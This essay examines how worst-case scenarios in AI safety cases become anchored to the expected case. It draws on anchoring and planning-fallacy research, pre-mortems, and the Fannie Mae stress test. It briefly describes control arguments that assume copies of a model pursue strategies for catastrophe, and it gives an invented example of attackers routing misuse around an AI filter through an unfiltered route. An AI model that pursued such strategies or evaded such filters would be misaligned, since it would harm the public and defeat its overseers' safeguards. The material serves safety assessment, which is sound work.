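# Why worst-case scenarios in AI safety cases stay close to the expected case

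## What a worst case is and how it can be anchored

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. The British nuclear industry began using safety cases formally in 1965, and *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces their later spread to cars, healthcare, high-rise buildings and AI. Interest in safety cases for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, dates mostly from 2024. Anthropic and Google DeepMind include them in their safety frameworks.

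Anyone who writes a safety case has an expected case in mind, which is the scenario they think most likely, along with the assumptions it rests on. The safety case usually also has a stated worst case, which is the most severe scenario it analyses, even if it goes by another name. Assessors often arrive at the worst case by making the expected case a little worse, and this can miss scenarios that are no less plausible and far more harmful. One psychological explanation is anchoring, the tendency of a judgement to stay too close to a starting value. The expected case could serve as that starting value. Other explanations fit many of the same facts, and it is hard to tell them apart.

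### Claim, argument and evidence

Suppose a developer wants to release a chatbot and claims that it cannot help anyone make a biological weapon. As evidence, the developer reports that the underlying model failed a series of laboratory-planning tasks, even after extra training meant to make it succeed. These results do not establish the claim on their own, because a model can fail some tasks and succeed at others, so the developer also needs an argument that connects the results to the claim.

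*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli et al., 2024) sets out the steps of an "inability argument". A red team, whose job is to attack the system, lists the strategies that a malicious user or the AI itself could follow. The team then designs test tasks so that a model that fails them could not carry out those strategies. The developer has to show that extra training reliably brings out whatever ability the model has, and that the model will gain no new ability while it is in use. The red team must also be good enough at finding strategies to stand in for real attackers.

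Feakins and colleagues consider this middle layer important. They criticise one published framework for resting the claim that an AI system poses no risk of novel cyberattack directly on evidence, with no argument connecting the two. Safety engineers use the term "paper safety" for cases that merely approve a conclusion without scrutinising it.

The requirement on the red team is the hardest to meet. Clymer and colleagues concede that a red team is unlikely to think of every strategy. For instance, users may combine the model with extra software that the team never tried. They also cite safety researcher Nancy Leveson's warning that safety arguments often leave out important threats and that evaluators may not notice. An omitted strategy is a defeater, a specific reason for doubting part of the case, and it can undermine the conclusion even when every test was sound.

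Some risk remains after the developer has counted all the safeguards. Engineers call this residual risk, and somebody has to decide whether to accept it. The stated worst case matters most when they make that decision, because they use it to judge how bad the remaining risk could get.

### Four meanings of "worst case"

Two assessors can disagree about a worst case because they mean different things by the term. In its loosest sense, it means the worst imaginable outcome, however improbable. Feakins and colleagues point out that this causes trouble in an ordinary risk assessment, which combines the probability of a harm with its severity. If there is even a negligible chance that releasing a model leads to existential catastrophe, the severity looks infinite and outweighs everything else. British safety regulation reduces the problem with the principle that risk should be "as low as reasonably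 practicable", which lets the person responsible stop reducing a risk once further effort would be grossly disproportionate to the gain. The worst imaginable outcome is also a poor guide to choosing between systems, because many different systems share the same one.

Emergency planners tend to use "worst case" to mean the worst outcome they judge credible. The UK Government's *National Risk Register 2025* (2025) is the public version of a classified assessment of the most serious risks facing the country. It covers 89 risks and gives a "reasonable worst-case scenario" for each, according to a summary in the Business Continuity Institute's *Navigating Risks in 2025* (2025). To call a scenario "reasonable", someone has to decide how bad an outcome can get before it is no longer credible. That decision is open to the same influences as other judgements, including anchoring.

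Forecasters and banks often use a stated percentile to define a worst case. A 99th-percentile loss is one that the assessor expects actual losses to exceed one time in a hundred. This is precise about how often worse outcomes occur, but it doesn't specify how bad they are. Two portfolios can have the same 99th-percentile loss even if one loses ten times as much as the other in the remaining 1% of cases. The percentile is also only as reliable as the probability distribution used to calculate it.

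The last sense is the maximum over a defined set of scenarios. The assessor lists the scenarios, or describes them by a rule, and takes the one with the greatest loss. Probability plays no further part once the set is fixed, so the result depends on which scenarios the set includes. Clymer and colleagues come close to this with "control arguments", which concern a model surrounded by safeguards. The starting assumption is that some users and some copies of the model will pursue their best available strategy for causing a catastrophe. A red team then tries to list those strategies and show that none works. An adversarial worst case is the most harmful scenario that a search or an opponent finds within stated limits.

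### Anchoring in the laboratory

*Judgment under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1974) describes the classic demonstration of anchoring. The experimenters spun a wheel of fortune in front of their subjects to produce a number between 0 and 100. The subjects first said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, then estimated the percentage by moving up or down from it. The median estimate was 25 for groups that started from 10 and 45 for groups that started from 65. Paying subjects for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

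The starting value can also come from a person's own partial calculation. Tversky and Kahneman gave high-school students five seconds to estimate the product of the numbers from 1 to 8. The median estimate was 512 among students who saw the sequence in ascending order and 2,250 among those who saw it in descending order. The correct answer is 40,320. Presumably both groups multiplied the first few terms and extrapolated from there, but not nearly far enough.

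Tversky and Kahneman also review several studies that bear more directly on worst cases, in which people gave a 1st and a 99th percentile for many unknown quantities. In most of the studies, about 30% of the true values fell outside that range, when only 2% should have. Tversky and Kahneman attribute this at least partly to anchoring. To find a high percentile, people start from a best estimate and adjust upward too little.

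To test the idea, they asked one group for the 10th or 90th percentile of 24 quantities, such as the air distance from New Delhi to Peking. They then showed that group's median answers to a second group and asked for the odds that each value exceeded the true one. Without bias, the second group should have given odds of 9 to 1, but its median was 3 to 1. Events that the percentile group had in effect put at 10% happened 24% of the time. The comparison is less clean than the wheel of fortune experiment, because the two groups answered different kinds of question as well as starting from different values, but it does show that how people are asked for an extreme value affects how extreme it is.

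Anchoring may also distort judgements about systems with many parts. In an experiment by Maya Bar-Hillel, subjects could bet on an event with a 50% chance or on drawing at least one red marble in seven tries, with a 10% chance each time. Most chose the first bet, although the second has about a 52% chance of winning (1 − 0.9⁷). Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people start from the small chance of success in a single draw and adjust too little. A reactor that malfunctions if any one essential component fails has the same structure, so they expected people to underestimate its probability of failure too.

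Nicholas Epley and Thomas Gilovich argued that anchoring works differently depending on where the anchor comes from. A person asked for the freezing point of vodka may generate their own anchor by starting from 0 °C, know that this is too high, and adjust downward. In *Putting Adjustment Back in the Anchoring and Adjustment Heuristic* (Epley and Gilovich, 2001), participants described adjusting only when they had generated the starting value themselves. Participants told to nod, a movement associated with accepting a value, stayed closer to the anchor than those told to shake their heads, again only with self-generated anchors. *The Anchoring-and-Adjustment Heuristic* (Epley and Gilovich, 2006) found that people stop adjusting once they reach a plausible value, unless they are able and willing to search for a more accurate one. Simmons et al. (2010) describe the same process as a loop of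 testing and adjusting. Because most people consider a wide range of values plausible, the loop tends to end on the side of the range nearest the anchor.

If safety assessors work this way, they worsen the expected case step by step until it seems bad enough, and so settle on one of the mildest scenarios they would accept as a worst case.

The basic anchoring effect has replicated very well. Klein, Ratliff and colleagues, in *Investigating Variation in Replicability*, put four anchoring questions to 6,344 participants in 36 samples, about quantities such as the population of Chicago and the height of Mount Everest. The effect appeared in every sample for every question. It ranged from 1.17 to 2.42 standard deviations, compared with 0.93 in the original study, which had a somewhat different design. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis of 2,601 effect sizes, puts the average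 at 0.825 and finds it still large after allowing for the literature's extensive publication bias. Results on prices are less consistent. Li, Maniadis and Sedikides (2020), in *Anchoring in Economics*, reviewed 53 studies of what people would pay or accept for goods, a literature in which strong early findings were followed by weaker and more mixed ones.

The evidence for the adjustment explanation is weaker than the evidence for the anchoring effect itself. Röseler, Incerti and colleagues (2025), in *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, reasoned that if people adjust step by step, less time should leave them closer to the anchor. In one of their four preregistered studies, participants estimated river lengths after a hint that was either twice or about half the true length. The high hints raised estimates by an average of 1,567 km, but time pressure made no reliable difference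 in that study or the other three. The researchers want to discard the current version of the model, though they still think some form of adjustment is the most promising idea. Attempts to replicate the 2006 experiments have also given the model little support. FORRT's *The Anchoring-and-Adjustment Heuristic*, in an online atlas of replications, lists one failure, which concerned whether a warning reduces the bias, and one mixed result. However, *A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators*, a preregistered experiment with 1,968 participants, found a pattern that fits adjustment better than some rival explanations.

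For safety cases, the conditions that strengthen or weaken anchoring matter more than the dispute over its mechanism. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* reports weaker or absent effects for random numbers, and the metastudy found that less informative anchors have smaller effects. An expected case is about as informative as an anchor can be, which suggests a strong effect but also means that staying near it is often sensible. The metastudy found smaller effects among people who felt they knew more about the subject, so specialists may be less affected. The meta-analysis links incentives to weaker anchoring, but the metastudy found that they made little or no difference. All of these experiments asked individuals for quick numerical answers, whereas a team writes a safety case over months or years, and the worst case in it is a scenario with many parts.

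### The anchored downside

A definition that does not depend on anyone's state of mind is useful, because a reader of a safety case has only the document. Fix a level of plausibility, and let S be the set of all scenarios at least as plausible as that level. Let L(s) be the loss in scenario s, in whatever unit the assessment uses, and let w be the stated worst case. The gap G is then

G = (maximum of L(s) over all s in S) − L(w).

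A convenient level is the plausibility of w itself. The stated worst case, w, then belongs to S, so the gap cannot be negative. A positive gap means that some scenario is at least as plausible as w and more harmful. If the gap is positive and the assessor built w from the expected case, w is an anchored downside.

Adding detail to a scenario lowers its probability, so a reviewer has to compare scenarios at a similar level of detail. Nobody can list all of S, but a reviewer who finds one worse scenario in S has a lower bound on the gap, and a systematic search may raise that bound.

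In an invented example, a company expects 1,000 attempts to misuse its AI model. A filter checks 99% of the traffic and misses 5% of the misuse in it. The remaining 1% of traffic takes a route without a filter. If misuse is spread over the routes like ordinary traffic, the filter checks 990 attempts and misses about 50, and the other 10 are never checked, so about 60 get through. For its worst case, the company doubles the miss rate to 10%. The filter then misses 99 attempts, and with the 10 unchecked ones, 109 get through.

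Suppose instead that the attackers learn about the uncovered route and choose it. All 1,000 attempts then pass, however good the filter is, and the gap is 1,000 − 109 = 891 passing attempts.

If q is the share of attempts on the uncovered route and m is the miss rate, the number of attempts that pass is 1,000 × (q + (1 − q) × m). The company varied m but not q.

| Scenario | q | m | Attempts that pass |
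|---|---|---|---|
| Expected case | 1% | 5% | about 60 |
| Stated worst case: miss rate doubles | 1% | 10% | 109 |
| Miss rate rises tenfold | 1% | 50% | 505 |
| Half the attackers use the uncovered route | 50% | 5% | 525 |
| All attackers use the uncovered route | 100% | any | 1,000 |

Even a tenfold rise in the miss rate does less damage than half the attackers finding the gap. The company's worst case raises the miss rate but still assumes that attackers behave like everyone else. This is an inherited assumption, because the stated worst case keeps it from the expected case without separate evidence. The alternative drops it and lets an opponent choose the route.

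Whether the scenario with 1,000 successes belongs in S depends on facts that the arithmetic leaves out. If the uncovered route is an old interface that public documentation still describes, one forum post might send everyone there. If finding it takes inside knowledge, the company may have good grounds for a low q, and it should state them. It cannot estimate q from its ordinary traffic, since ordinary users have no reason to look for a way round the filter.

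### Other explanations for a mild downside

An anchored downside is a property of a document, and psychological anchoring is only one possible cause. Incentives are another, since a company that wants to release a product, or a contractor who wants to finish a job, gains from a worst case that the system survives. Tversky and Kahneman distinguished the biases they described from wishful thinking and the effects of payoffs. This distinction matters in practice because showing an assessor a different starting value may reduce anchoring but will do little to counter a financial interest.

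Confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and favour evidence for a conclusion one already holds, is harder to separate from anchoring. Someone writing a safety case sets out to show that a system is safe, and may run the tests most likely to support that conclusion. A sign of confirmation bias would be that the writer ignored or explained away available contrary evidence. Anchoring can occur without such evidence, because it only requires that the worst-case estimate moved too little from its starting point.

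Sometimes assessors leave out a harmful scenario because they do not know enough. Tversky and Kahneman observe that people may grossly underestimate a risk when some of the dangers are hard to conceive of or do not come to mind. If no one at the time could have described the scenario, it would be unfair to call the omission a bias. Whether lack of knowledge explains the omission depends on whether specialists had already written about the scenario and whether their work had reached the assessor.

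Assessors also leave things out on purpose. Clymer and colleagues limit the safety cases they describe to a particular setting and period of use, and to harms above a chosen severity, such as billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. Such limits are legitimate when the document states them, but a later reader may mistake the worst case within them for the worst case overall.

These causes can also operate together, and records from real projects seldom show which one was responsible. Proving anchoring in the strict sense would require giving comparable teams the same evidence but different expected cases, then checking whether their worst cases differed. Organisations almost never do this, so the best available evidence is usually a series of drafts. If the stated worst case moved each time the expected case did, while the evidence about the danger stayed the same, anchoring is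 a serious possibility. Even then, the team may just have been following a rule, such as adding a fixed margin to the expected figure.

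## Forecasters asked for the worst that could happen, and the pre-mortem

The worst case in a safety case is hard to check because the events it describes are rare and may never happen. Everyday forecasts are easier to check because people finish a thesis or a programming job within weeks or months. A researcher can ask them for a worst case in advance and then see how often the outcome was worse.

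Much of this research concerns the planning fallacy, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky named in 1979. People who commit it are confident that their own project will go as planned, even though they know that most similar projects ran late. In 1957, the planners of the Sydney Opera House expected to finish it by early 1963 for $7 million. A scaled-down version opened in 1973 and cost $102 million. Promoters of big public projects may give low estimates on purpose to win political approval, so ordinary tasks are a better test of how people think.

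### Worst-case dates for a thesis

*Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (Buehler, Griffin and Ross, 1994) reports a study of 37 psychology students at the University of Waterloo who were close to finishing an honours thesis. In telephone interviews, each student predicted, as accurately as possible, when they would submit it. They also gave one date assuming everything went as well as it possibly could, and another assuming everything went as poorly as it possibly could. The course coordinator then recorded when each thesis came in.

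| | Average days after the survey | Students who had submitted by their own date |
|---|---|---|
| Best case | 27.4 | 4 of 37 |
| Prediction | 33.9 | 11 of 37 |
| Worst case | 48.6 | 18 of 37 |
| Actual submission | 55.5 | |

The averages column covers only the 33 students who finished, while the counts column includes all 37. The other four had still not submitted two semesters after the survey, so the averages understate how late the whole group was. The counts correspond to the 10.8%, 29.7% and 48.7% that Buehler and colleagues report.

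The students who completed their work finished an average of 21.6 days later than they had predicted. Their worst-case predictions allowed for 14.7 of those days, or about two thirds. The remaining difference of 6.9 days was not statistically significant, so the study does not establish that the worst-case dates were too early on average. But an average is a poor test of a worst case, because hardly anyone should miss a date that assumes everything goes as badly as it can. Yet 19 of the 37 students missed theirs, so the dates were in effect median estimates.

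The students also did not add their extra time where they needed it. Their worst-case dates were off by an average of 23.2 days, early or late, about the same as the 22.6 days for their ordinary predictions. Many ordinary predictions were nearly right, while a minority were far too early. The worst-case dates were too late for some students, who had added time they did not need, and too early for others, who had added far too little.

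Moving a date back by two weeks is what we would expect from someone anchoring on their prediction, but the researchers did not vary the starting value, so the study can't show anchoring in the strict sense. A later experiment in the same paper suggests a simpler explanation. The researchers asked 78 students to think aloud while predicting when they would finish an assignment. In the 67 usable recordings, an average of 71% of a student's thoughts concerned plans for doing the work, 7% concerned past experience, and 3% concerned problems that might arise. Because the students thought so little about problems, they had little from which to build a worst case.

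They also believed their predictions. In another of the experiments, students were 74% certain on average that they would finish an academic project by the time they predicted, but only 37% of the projects were finished by then. Telling some of them beforehand that the researchers would check their accuracy made no difference. The bias disappeared when the researchers had students connect their past completion times to the new prediction, which is the idea behind reference-class forecasting.

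### Writing a worst case and then ignoring it

If people neglect problems, an obvious remedy is to have them write the problems down. *People Focus on Optimistic Scenarios and Disregard Pessimistic Scenarios* (Newby-Clark, Ross and colleagues, 2000) reports five experiments on whether this works. In the first, 78 students each chose an assignment due within three weeks and wrote a best-case, worst-case or realistic scenario for completing it. They then gave the date they would finish if the scenario came true, followed by the date they really expected to finish.

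| Scenario the student wrote | Finish date in the scenario | Finish date the student really expected |
|---|---|---|
| Best case | 2.4 days before the deadline | 1.5 days before |
| Realistic | 1.4 days before | 1.1 days before |
| Worst case | 0.7 days after | 1.4 days before |

The worst-case scenarios contained nearly six problems each, compared with fewer than one in the realistic scenarios, and they ended after the deadline. Yet students who had just written a worst case were no more cautious in their own predictions than the other students. None of the students expected to miss the deadline, but 20% of those the researchers could follow up did.

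The thesis students' worst cases were too mild, whereas the worst-case dates here were, if anything, too pessimistic on average. This may be because a deadline limits how late most people finish, and the thesis course had no firm deadline. The failure here was that the worst case did not affect the prediction. A safety case can fail in the same way if it contains a severe scenario but the people accepting the residual risk still reason from the expected case.

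One possible reason is that the students did not believe their worst cases, which they rated 4.2 out of 10 for plausibility, compared with 8.6 for realistic scenarios. So in the second experiment Newby-Clark and colleagues dropped the request for a worst case. They asked 107 students to describe how they would complete an assignment. The students then imagined that it had not happened that way and described what happened instead, and they did this a second time. They could make the later versions as gloomy or cheerful as they liked.

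The later versions were only slightly gloomier, averaging fewer than two problems each. In the second, the finish was only about five hours later than in the first, and in the third it was about a day later. Students still found them less plausible than their original plan, and in a statistical analysis only the date in the original plan helped to predict their final answer. For anyone writing a safety case, the small number of problems may matter most, because people who only had to produce a different story mostly produced one in which things went slightly worse.

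The fourth experiment varied plausibility and pessimism separately. About five weeks before the Canadian tax deadline, 98 students wrote a story about completing their tax return. The researchers told them whether the return in the story should go out on 2 April or on deadline day, 30 April, and whether the events should be likely or unlikely. Students who wrote a plausible optimistic story expected to finish 19 days early, compared with 12 for an implausible one. Among those who wrote pessimistic stories, plausibility made no reliable difference (14 days early against 16). Newby-Clark and colleagues concluded that people disregard pessimistic scenarios however plausible they are. That conclusion is a little strong, since the experiment had no neutral baseline: every group wrote a story before making a prediction.

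Another 98 students then each read one of these stories, along with the instructions its writer had received, and predicted when the writer would actually finish. They took the pessimistic stories seriously, expecting those writers to finish 6 days before the deadline, compared with 22 days for the writers of optimistic stories. But they gave both kinds of story too much weight. Among the writers the researchers managed to trace, those with pessimistic stories finished about 13 days early and those with optimistic stories about 11.

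The researchers attribute the difference to motivation, since the writers wanted to finish early and the observers did not care whether they did. They acknowledge that the observers also knew less about the task and the person. Anchoring is another possible explanation, because a writer already had a plan to start from, while the observer's most obvious starting value was the date in the story. Either way, an outsider who reads a worst case will probably give it more weight than its author does, but may still give it too much or too little.

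Newby-Clark and colleagues mention other studies in which people did change their forecasts after imagining or explaining an unwelcome result in a presidential election or a job search. They suggest that people feel less control over such events than over their own assignments, where they assume they can deal with any obstacle. That assumption is also natural for engineers who will be on hand to fix whatever goes wrong.

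Even on personal tasks the evidence is mixed. *Backward planning* (Wiese, Buehler and Griffin, 2016) cites a 2010 study by Peetz, Buehler and Wilson in which people predicted longer completion times after a prompt to focus on obstacles, and two earlier studies in which similar prompts had no effect. It then tests a less direct approach. In one experiment, 232 students imagined getting ready for a dinner date at 8 p.m., starting at 2 p.m. Some planned the steps in order, and others began with the last step and worked back. Across four experiments, people who planned backwards predicted later finishing times, and in the one that tracked real completion times their predictions were less biased. Working backwards may have made them notice more obstacles, because it interrupts the smooth story in which one step leads to the next.

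### Ranges that ignore the confidence level

Software companies often ask developers for the minimum and maximum hours a job will take, along with a level of confidence that the true figure will fall between them. A 98% range should be much wider than an 80% range. For *The Ignorance of Confidence Levels in Minimum-Maximum Software Development Effort Intervals*, Jørgensen paid 62 experienced developers their normal fees to estimate the work in building a system that recommends running shoes. He asked half of them for a range that should contain the true figure 98 times out of 100, and the other half for one that should contain it 80 times out of 100.

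He measured the width of each range as a multiple of the developer's best estimate. The median was 0.44 for the 98% group and 0.40 for the 80% group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Judging by the errors in two sets of past projects, the 98% ranges should have been about two and a half times as wide. The study was too small to rule out a modest effect of the instructions, but it would almost certainly have detected one that large.

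In *Better Sure than Safe*, Jørgensen, Teigen and Moløkken found the same with 105 programming students, whom they divided into groups, each assigned one of four confidence levels. The last column of the table shows how wide the students' ranges would have needed to be if their 50% ranges were right and the possible outcomes followed a normal distribution.

| Confidence requested | Median width of the range | Width needed |
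|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 75% | 0.7 | 1.4 |
| 90% | 0.7 | 2.0 |
| 99% | 0.7 | 3.1 |

The researchers think that someone asked for both a 50% and a 99% range would probably make the 99% range wider. But assessors are usually asked for only one. If an expert gives a "99th-percentile" figure by judgement alone, readers may learn very little from the label about how often the outcome will be worse.

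Jørgensen and colleagues looked at more than 100 projects in six organisations and found only three with usable records of both the estimated ranges and the actual hours. The ranges had no formal confidence level, but the developers had meant them to be very unlikely to miss. In the three projects, the ranges contained the actual hours for 33%, 44% and 21% of activities. Many of the misses were activities that took less time than the minimum, so the ranges were too narrow, but these figures don't show that the maximums in particular were too low.

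Another of their studies does show maximums that were too low. Twenty professionals at an e-commerce company estimated how many hours a project would take. They didn't know that the company had already completed it, in about 2,400 hours. Each gave a best estimate and a 90% range. All 20 best estimates fell below 2,400 hours, and so did 18 of the 20 maximums. One developer estimated 220 hours with a maximum of 400. This was a single project, and it may have gone worse than it had to, but the project leader recalled no exceptional problems, and a 90% range should allow for ordinary ones.

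The participants then discussed the project in teams of four, and each team agreed on a joint range. Two of the five team ranges contained the true figure. Discussion raised the best estimates without widening the ranges relative to them, so the teams did better by improving their expected case.

The only two people whose ranges reached 2,400 hours were "engagement managers", who deal with contracts and customers. The project managers and developers, who knew most about the technical work, gave the lowest estimates. Jørgensen and colleagues suggest that developers broke the job into detailed activities and overlooked some, while the less technical staff compared it with whole projects they remembered. With five people in each role, this is weak evidence, but it suggests caution about a worst case that specialists assemble component by component.

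Jørgensen argues that people give narrow ranges because they have no method for telling 80% confidence from 98% and so ignore the number, rather than because they are overconfident. People also have social reasons to keep a range narrow. One developer told the researchers that a very wide range "will be interpreted as a total lack of competence". He preferred to be wrong more often than to give a range that nobody could use. An exercise in imagining failures would not have solved his problem, because he did not lack imagination.

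### How a pre-mortem works

The pre-mortem deals with some of these social pressures. A hospital holds a post-mortem to learn why a patient died. In a pre-mortem, a project team imagines that the "patient" is already dead, at a time when it can still change the plan. The psychologist Gary Klein (2007), in *Performing a Project Premortem*, describes the steps:

1. The team hears a briefing on the plan.
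2. The leader announces that the project has failed spectacularly.
3. For several minutes, everyone writes down every reason they can think of for the failure, working alone. They include things they would normally be too polite to mention.
4. Starting with the project manager, each person reads out one reason, and they keep going round until they have recorded them all.
5. The project manager looks through the list for ways to strengthen the plan.

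The leader of a pre-mortem asks people to explain why the project failed, instead of asking what might go wrong, as in an ordinary risk meeting. Because the failure is assumed, nobody looks disloyal for raising a problem. Klein describes a pre-mortem for a project to provide algorithms to military planners. A man who had stayed silent through a long kickoff meeting pointed out that one algorithm would take hours to run on the laptops used in the field. The developers already had a much faster version but had been reluctant to mention it.

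Contractors at the Savannah River nuclear site began using the method soon after Klein's article appeared. EFCOG's *Use of Premortem Technique in Risk Identification*, a guide from a group of US Department of Energy contractors, has the organisers invite a few "wild card" members from outside the project. The facilitator describes a disaster with lawsuits and dismissals, and the team then writes in silence for up to 20 minutes. Members read out one risk at a time so that the first speaker doesn't name all the risks on everyone else's lists.

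The exercise changes the anchor, because the team starts from a failure and works back to its causes instead of starting from the expected case and making it worse. However, the leader has to choose the failure. Suppose the company with the misuse filter described earlier told its team that the filter had missed twice as many attacks as expected. The team would look for reasons filters miss things, and might never think of the route that has no filter. It would be much more useful to tell the team that attackers got nearly everything through.

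### What pre-mortems have been shown to change

A pre-mortem could help by producing more reasons for failure, lowering confidence in the plan, or making the worst case more severe or better calibrated. There is good evidence that it lowers confidence and reasonable evidence that it produces more reasons, but much less evidence that it improves the worst case.

Klein supports the method with a 1989 experiment by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington. He writes that imagining an event has already happened improves people's ability to "correctly identify reasons for future outcomes by 30%". This overstates the result, according to *The premortem*, a chapter on Jason Collins's website. People in the experiment gave about 30% more reasons when they treated an event as certain, but the researchers did not assess whether the reasons were good. EFCOG nevertheless tells its members that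 studies showed an increase of up to 30% in the ability to identify risks.

Teams produce long lists of risks in pre-mortems. The 39 pre-mortems in EFCOG's review yielded 1,232 risks, or about 32 each, in sessions of roughly three hours. In *Premortems in Game Development Teams* (Roose, Lehman and Veinott, 2023), ten teams designing video games gave an average of 17.8 distinct reasons for failure. Neither source had a comparison group, so we can't tell how many risks the same people would have found in an ordinary meeting.

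The effect on confidence has better support. In a 2010 experiment by Veinott, Klein and Wiggins, which *The premortem* summarises, 178 university students evaluated a plan for a lockdown during an H1N1 flu outbreak. A pre-mortem reduced their confidence in the plan about twice as much as listing pros and cons, or cons alone. In *Premortem* (Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott, 2020), 53 students assessed a university's plan for responding to a security breach. Their confidence fell more after a pre-mortem than after imagining that the plan had succeeded or after an unrelated task. A second experiment, with 43 students, found no reliable difference between groups and individuals.

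Lower confidence is only useful if people act on it, and the results on that are less encouraging. In the lockdown experiment, confidence recovered after the students thought of solutions, most of all in the pre-mortem group. The game teams' problems often came from overly complex designs, and although most teams found solutions, few scaled their designs back. Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer (2021), in *Problems with Premortems*, ran three preregistered studies and a pilot with 2,345 people who were predicting basketball or fantasy football results, setting health goals or solving anagrams. The pre-mortem lowered their confidence, especially compared with imagining success. It also made them more likely to blame the imagined failure on things outside their control, such as luck or the weather, and it did not lead them to do more to improve their results.

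If people writing a safety case respond the same way, a pre-mortem could leave them with a list of external misfortunes and a set of remedies that restores their confidence in the original plan. A reviewer would want to check whether the stated worst case changed after the exercise, since they could list many risks and still leave it unchanged.

The best evidence that pre-mortems uncover more severe scenarios comes from a trial by Gallop and Bischoff. Gallop's dissertation, *How to Catch a Black Swan*, describes it as a comparison with brainstorming. According to *The premortem*, 101 experienced programme managers and engineers worked in teams of four to six on a plan to add a new type of fuse to a torpedo. The plan came from a real project that had run into serious problems nobody had foreseen. Each team had 45 minutes to find risks and suggest changes. A panel of experts scored the results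 without knowing which method each team had used, and checked whether any of the risks matched the real project's unforeseen problems.

The pre-mortem teams found more risks that the panel considered both creative and plausible, and they were better at finding the ones the real project had missed. The test was whether people could find a harmful scenario that earlier planners had left out, which is close to what a safety case needs. But there were few teams, somewhere between 17 and 25 across both methods, and all of them worked on the same torpedo.

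EFCOG's records are evidence to the contrary. For 19 projects, the contractors graded the severity of each risk. About 19% of the risks from pre-mortems were in the top two categories, 41% were moderate and 40% were low. A later element-by-element review of each project found additional risks with much the same mix of severities. Pre-mortems supplied 313 of the 425 risks in the final registers, or 74%, but they came first and so had the first chance to find the obvious ones. The records support the conclusion that a pre-mortem finds many risks quickly, and that a systematic review afterwards finds others that are just as serious.

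The pre-mortem studies described here measured reasons, confidence, actions and the quality of the risks, but they did not test calibration. To do that, researchers would need to ask for a worst-case figure after a pre-mortem and count how often the outcome exceeded it. Buehler and colleagues made this kind of count with the thesis dates.

### Asking for the extremes in another way

If the best guess acts as an anchor, asking people for the extremes before their best guess might help. Newby-Clark and colleagues cite an experiment by Byram (1997) in which people gave an optimistic or a pessimistic prediction before their real one. The order made no difference to the real prediction or its accuracy.

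Their own third experiment had a similar design. Some of the 99 students wrote a worst case and then a best case, some wrote them in the opposite order, and some wrote neither. The students then predicted when they would really finish an assignment. Those who began with the worst case expected to finish 1.2 days before the deadline, compared with about 2 days for each of the other groups, but the differences were not statistically significant.

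For safety cases, the extremes matter more than the best guess. Students who wrote the worst case first gave best and worst dates that were 3.4 days apart on average, compared with 1.7 days for those who wrote the best case first. But most of the extra width came from more optimistic best cases, and the worst-case date moved by only about 0.6 days. The researchers did not test the width directly. They did find that both the students and outside raters judged the worst-first group's scenarios less plausible. Starting with the extremes may therefore produce more extreme scenarios that people find easier to dismiss.

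Training people to think about the limits of their estimates helps somewhat. Jørgensen and colleagues describe a study by Connolly and Dean in which student programmers' 98% ranges contained the true figure 60% of the time. Training and explicit attention to the minimum and maximum raised this to about 70%.

Another approach is to supply the range and ask for the probability. In *Uncertainty Intervals Versus Interval Uncertainty*, Jørgensen and Teigen (2002) had developers judge how likely it was that the actual effort would fall between, for example, 50% and 200% of their best estimate. Jørgensen and Teigen report that this made the ranges significantly more accurate than the usual method, and they think a weaker anchoring effect is part of the reason. The question also spares developers the embarrassment of proposing a wide range, and they can answer it by recalling how often a job took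 more than twice as long as they expected.

The limits in that example still depend on the best estimate, so they will be wrong if the estimate is wrong. Doubling the best estimate would have reached 2,400 hours for only eight of the 20 professionals who estimated the 2,400-hour project. An assessor can avoid this problem by basing the limit on something else, such as a loss the organisation could not survive, and then asking how likely a worse outcome is.

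In a method called SPIES (subjective probability interval estimates), the assessor divides all possible outcomes into intervals, including open-ended ones at the extremes, and gives each interval a probability so that the total is 100%. A range for any confidence level can then be calculated from these probabilities, so nobody has to judge what 98% confidence feels like. The person who draws up the intervals still has to think of the extremes, but everyone else must then give them a probability. For the thesis students, one interval could have been "not finished within two semesters", which happened to four of the 37. They had no obvious way to express that outcome when asked for a worst-case date.

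## The stress test that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac passed

The students and developers in these studies chose their own worst cases. A regulator can instead set the worst case by rule, as the United States did for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two companies that buy mortgages from lenders or guarantee them against default. By June 2008, they held or guaranteed about $5.2 trillion of home loans. They had passed their official stress test every quarter for six years, but a few months later they were insolvent.

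### How the regulator built its worst case

A 1992 law created a regulator, the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight (OFHEO), and required it to use a stress test to set the companies' capital. Each company had to hold enough capital to absorb its losses and survive ten years of severe conditions, plus 30% for management and operational problems. OFHEO took almost a decade to finish the rule, which came into force in 2002.

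The law also required OFHEO to base the severe conditions on the worst losses on loans from at least two consecutive years in neighbouring states with at least 5% of the US population (Frame, Gerardi and Willen, 2015, *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing*). OFHEO chose loans from 1983 and 1984 in Arkansas, Louisiana, Mississippi and Oklahoma, 14.9% of which defaulted within ten years. For house prices, it used the path from 1984 to 1993 in a census division that covers three of those states and Texas. Prices there rose by about 2% over the first ten quarters before they began to fall.

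The interest-rate scenarios started from current rates. In one, the yield on ten-year government bonds rose by 75%, and in the other it fell by half. Changes were generally capped at six percentage points. Because rates were low in March 2002, OFHEO (2002) applied a rise of only 3.71 points. A formula like this keeps the worst case close to present conditions even if nobody makes an error of judgement.

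Both companies passed the first test. Fannie Mae needed $20.2 billion of capital and had $26.3 billion, while Freddie Mac needed $5.7 billion and had $21.4 billion. OFHEO acknowledged that a recent 24% rise in house prices had helped, since borrowers with valuable homes are less likely to default. The economists Joseph Stiglitz, Jonathan Orszag and Peter Orszag concluded in a paper published by Fannie Mae that a company meeting the standard had an "effectively zero" risk of insolvency. On 6 September 2008, the government took control of both companies, which eventually received $187.5 billion from the Treasury.

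### Prices and defaults after 2006

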